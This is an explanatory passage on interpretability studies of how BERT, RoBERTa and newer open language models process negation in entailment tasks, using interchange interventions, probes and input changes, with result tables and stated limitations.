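One way to test such a theory is an interchange intervention, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think that the network adds the first two numbers and stores their sum at a particular place before adding the third. We can check this in three steps:

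1. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and save the state at that place, which should stand for 9.
2. Run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the state at that place with the saved one.
3. Look at the output. If the theory is right, it will be 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

The same method works for negation. In 2020, Geiger and colleagues wrote down a simple algorithm that solves MoNLI, their noun-swapping test:

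1. Work out whether the hypothesis has the more general noun or the more specific one.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the result.
3. Answer "entailment" for "more general" and "neutral" for "more specific".

The example below uses two pairs of nouns from their paper in invented sentences.

| Run | Premise | Hypothesis | Noun in hypothesis | "Not" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | She did not see trees | She did not see elms | more specific | yes | entailment |
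| B | She saw pugs | She saw dogs | more general | no | entailment |
| A, with the noun relation from B | She did not see trees | She did not see elms | more general (copied) | yes | neutral |

The algorithm predicts a change to "neutral" if the copied state carries B's noun relation and the rest of the network then applies A's "not". The change can't come from copying B's answer, because both original runs end in "entailment". If the answer stays the same, the relation may be stored somewhere else, or the model may not use this algorithm.

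A probe provides weaker evidence. It is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the noun relation, from a model's internal state. If it succeeds, the state contains that information, but the model may not use it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues built a network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. In the 2020 study, probes could predict the noun relation at 34 of the 36 places examined in BERT, so they did little to show where BERT uses it.

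### BERT and the noun relation

The 2020 study examined the BERT model fine-tuned on MoNLI's "not" items. The 36 places were the two swapped nouns and a special token at the start of the input, each at 12 layers. Testing every pair of items at every place would have taken almost 300 million swaps, so Geiger and colleagues tried a random sample, picked the most promising place (the hypothesis noun at the third layer) and ran about 7 million swaps there.

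They found four groups of items, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 members, within which every swap had the predicted effect. If swaps changed the answer at random, even one group of more than 20 would be extremely unlikely. That comparison is a little too easy, because swaps between two items with the same noun relation shouldn't change the answer, so they would come out as predicted even at a place that has no effect on it. The informative swaps are those that should reverse the answer, and each group contains many of them.

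The four groups cover 245 of MoNLI's 2,678 items, or about 9%, so Geiger and colleagues claim only that BERT partially follows the algorithm. The true share could be larger, because BERT may store the relation in different places for different sentences and the search for groups was not exhaustive.

Even if BERT matched the algorithm perfectly, its method would not be correct in general, because the algorithm reverses its result whenever "not" appears, whatever the scope. It would therefore fail on the ScoNe-NLI item about a cowboy who "did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse". An intervention can show that a model follows a particular algorithm, but researchers still have to check on which inputs that algorithm gives the right answer.

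The 2021 study applied the method to sentences with two quantifiers, such as "Every baker eats no bread". On a difficult split of this data, BERT scored 88% and a recurrent network scored 46%. Interventions showed that BERT partly followed an algorithm that compares the two sentences in each pair phrase by phrase and combines the results. The recurrent network showed no such structure.

### Removing information from the state

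Another kind of intervention deletes information instead of replacing it. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, tried this on NLI-XY, a test in which the label depends on just two features: the relation between two swapped terms and the monotonicity of their position. They trained a probe to find one feature, removed the part of the state that the probe had used, and repeated this until new probes did no better than always giving the most common answer. They then passed the altered state to the model's classification head. These are the results for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MultiNLI and HELP, the set of monotonicity examples:

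| Information removed | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Change in NLI-XY accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word relation | 80.6% | 40.2% | +0.1 points |
| Monotonicity | 87.7% | 41.4% | −0.1 points |
| Both together | 64.5% | 20.5% | +0.3 points |
| The correct label itself | 78.1% | 40.6% | −1.6 points |

The first three rows suggest that the model uses neither feature, but the last row undermines that conclusion because the model still got about 78% of items right after the procedure removed the information about the answer that the probe could detect. The state probably holds the same information in many forms, and the procedure deletes too few of them. In another RoBERTa model, however, removing the label lowered accuracy by 16.5 points.

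Rozanova and colleagues then did the opposite and kept only the parts the probes had picked out. Accuracy rose quickly as they restored the parts linked to the word relation, but restoring the parts linked to monotonicity did not raise it much faster than restoring randomly chosen parts. This is some evidence that the models use the word relation, but it is not conclusive, because a part chosen for one feature may also carry others correlated with it.

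### Changing the sentence instead

Researchers can also intervene on the input, which doesn't require access to the model's internal state. In *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024) replaced either the pair of terms or the sentence around them. Only some of these replacements should change the label. For example, "There are no students yet" entails "There are no first-year students yet", and replacing "students" with "people" and "first-year students" with "women" doesn't change the label.

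| Model and training data | Answer changed when it should | Answer changed when it should not | MultiNLI, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 35.0% | 34.1% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 61.3% | 34.3% | 94.1% |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI and HELP | 75.4% | 27.6% | 66.8% |
| BART, MultiNLI | 61.8% | 34.2% | 94.0% |
| BART, MultiNLI and HELP | 76.6% | 26.8% | 80.2% |

The first two result columns are for replaced terms. BERT changed its answer about equally often whether or not it should have, so its changes had little to do with the relation between the terms. RoBERTa and BART did better, especially after training on HELP, but that training lowered their MultiNLI scores by 27 and 14 points.

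The RoBERTa model trained only on MultiNLI was among the least responsive to changes in the surrounding sentence, although it scored 94% on MultiNLI itself. Adding SNLI, ANLI and a fact-checking set to its training did not make it more responsive, but adding HELP did. An earlier version of the paper, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (2023), suggests that such models answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has the more general term, regardless of the rest of the sentence. BERT's errors on MoNLI's "not" items before fine-tuning fit the same rule.

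### How newer models process "not"

The models discussed so far were all fine-tuned to choose entailment labels. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models that continue text, using prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models ranked the right word above a wrong one, such as "frog", in only 45% to 58% of cases. Without the "not", they ranked the right word higher in 92% to 97% of cases.

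Adding "not" did shift the models' preference towards the right word in at least 95% of cases, but often not far enough. Zhou and colleagues found that some later layers have the opposite effect, promoting words associated with the negated term. When they stopped those layers from moving information between tokens, accuracy rose to between 64% and 69%. They report the best result from any choice of layers, so part of the gain may be due to chance. Accuracy was also still far lower than on the prompts without "not".

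They also asked whether a model suppresses the negated idea or builds a new one, as when "not a gas" becomes "solid". In Llama 3.1 8B, information about the "not" reaches the negated phrase within the first few layers. Around layer 14, information about the whole phrase moves to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Another language model judged that at least one of nine middle layers promoted a word related to the new idea for more than 80% of prompts. Suppression of the negated idea appeared in just over 30%. Some matches will be accidental because there were ten words to judge from each layer, but matches were most common around layer 14, and accuracy fell sharply when the researchers disabled those layers.

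Yoon and colleagues also found both processes when they studied questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" Gemma 3 12B retrieves "Madrid" less strongly, keeps the information that the answer should be a city, and promotes a city that is mostly the same whichever one it has to avoid. One component's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model avoided the original answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated that answer. The "not" therefore seems to affect the model even when it answers wrongly. This makes it less likely that the model simply treats the word as a typing error, although a model unsure whether the "not" was intended might also show a weaker effect.

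Finding a negation word and finding its scope also seem to differ inside the models. Yanaka and Yamamoto condensed ten worked examples into a single list of numbers and inserted it into a run without examples. On items that the models could solve with the examples, this recovered 80% to 90% of the correct answers for finding the negation word, but at most about half for finding its scope.

### Match the event, then compare

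None of these newer studies used premises and hypotheses. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, returned to entailment with models that had no extra training for the task. They propose that a model first checks whether the premise and hypothesis describe the same event, then whether both affirm it or both deny it. In symbols:

result = m × p × q

Here m is 1 if the subject, verb and object all match and 0 otherwise. The polarity of the premise, p, is +1 if the sentence is affirmative and −1 if it is negative, and q is the same for the hypothesis. A result of +1 means entailment, −1 contradiction and 0 neutral. For the premise "John did not visit PlaceA", p is −1:

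| Hypothesis | m | p × q | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John visited PlaceA | 1 | −1 × +1 = −1 | −1 | contradiction |
| John did not visit PlaceA | 1 | −1 × −1 = +1 | +1 | entailment |
| John visited PlaceB | 0 | −1 × +1 = −1 | 0 | neutral |

The researchers first checked whether models could do the task. In the last column below, one of three premises matches the hypothesis and the other two are distractors.

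| Model | Events match | Events do not match | Three premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7% | 94.8% | 98.1% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3% | 98.9% | 89.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1% | 57.4% | 91.6% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9% | 51.7% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |

Four of the seven models scored below 60% when the events did not match. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 answered "true" to almost everything, which gives 50% in the other two columns. Doan and colleagues only examined the internal states of Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, so their findings describe models that can already do the task.

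With three premises, adding or removing a "not" in the matching premise shifted Qwen3-8B's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in a distractor. The ratio was 15 for Phi-4 Mini. Both models evidently used the right premise.

### Copying one quantity at a time

A token's internal state holds many kinds of information, so copying the whole state would change more than one quantity in the formula. For each quantity, Doan and colleagues trained a search procedure to find a small part of the state that, when copied alone, changes the answer as the formula predicts. They kept the model's weights fixed and ran the final tests on events that were not used in the search.

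One test separates a sentence's polarity from the answer by using two runs. Both sentences are affirmative in the first run and negative in the second, and the answer is "entailment" in each. Copying only the hypothesis's polarity from the second run into the first should produce "contradiction", which neither run gave by itself.

The researchers ran several such tests for each quantity. The table gives the lowest share of swaps with the predicted result across those tests, at the best layer for each quantity.

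| Quantity copied | Phi-4 Mini, end of hypothesis | Phi-4 Mini, just before answering | Qwen3-8B, end of hypothesis | Qwen3-8B, just before answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the premise | 68.3% | 41.7% | 70.2% | 15.3% |
| Polarity of the hypothesis | 77.0% | 52.4% | 88.1% | 13.3% |
| Whether the events match | 88.4% | 68.9% | 90.7% | 62.9% |
| Whether the polarities agree | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.3% |

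The pattern fits a computation in stages. The polarity of each sentence is easiest to identify soon after the model has read the sentences. By the time the model answers, mostly the comparison between the polarities remains.

The near-perfect score in the last row is weaker evidence than it appears, because when the events match, the polarities agree exactly when the answer is true. The copied part may therefore contain only the answer. The tests for the other three quantities rule out this explanation, so their lower scores are more informative.

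In a further experiment, Doan and colleagues started from a pair with different events, whose label is neutral, and copied in two quantities together. They took "the events match" from one run and the polarity comparison from another neutral pair. Qwen3-8B then gave the predicted answer in 92% of cases where that answer was "false" and 98% where it was "true". For Phi-4 Mini, the figures were 63% and 92%. Copying either quantity alone worked at most 12.5% of the time, so the two quantities act together.

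However, the polarity comparison did not keep the same meaning across pairs. When the researchers copied it from a pair with different events into a pair with matching events, the answer should have stayed the same if the copied value matched the original, but it did so in only 0.1% to 13.5% of those cases. The search may have caused this, because its training included such swaps only when the answer was supposed to flip. Either way, the experiments don't establish that the models compute p × q when the events differ, which the formula doesn't require.

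### Other negations and MultiNLI

The search used only "did not", but the part of the state it found for comparing polarities also worked for "didn't", "never", "did not ever", "failed to" and "it is not the case that". At least 98% of swaps from "did not" sentences gave the predicted answer. "Failed to" contains no negation word, so the models must represent more than the presence of "not". But all these pairs had matching events, so the copied part could again be the answer itself.

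Doan and colleagues tested more natural sentences using 155 MultiNLI pairs, each in four versions with negation in neither sentence, only the premise, only the hypothesis, or both. Qwen3-8B labelled 80% of the 620 items correctly and Phi-4 Mini 55%. Copying the polarity comparison at the position just before the answer reversed the label as predicted in 83% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 65% for Phi-4 Mini. Copying it at the end of the hypothesis did so in only 26% and 37%. The part of the computation closest to the final answer therefore carried over best to MultiNLI.

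The researchers also kept only sets whose labels follow the formula's pattern. This leaves out pairs like the one about Field Marshal Pibul, where the negation makes no difference. The results therefore don't show how often the formula applies to ordinary text.

The formula fails on some sentences with quantified subjects, a limit that Doan and colleagues acknowledge. "No one visited PlaceA" contradicts "John visited PlaceA", but the formula gives "neutral" because the subjects differ. The formula also fails when one term subsumes another. "She didn't buy fruit" entails "She didn't buy apples", but the formula misses this because the objects don't match. A model that handles these sentences correctly must be doing more than the formula describes.

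The controlled sentences were also very simple. Each had a name, a verb and one of six placeholder objects or places, and at most one premise matched the hypothesis. Both models are small by the standards of 2026. Even where a swap works, the copied part may carry another feature that correlates with the intended one, and the tests did not separate the two. Stronger models might use the same steps or different ones, but outside researchers can't run these experiments on commercial models whose internal states are private.
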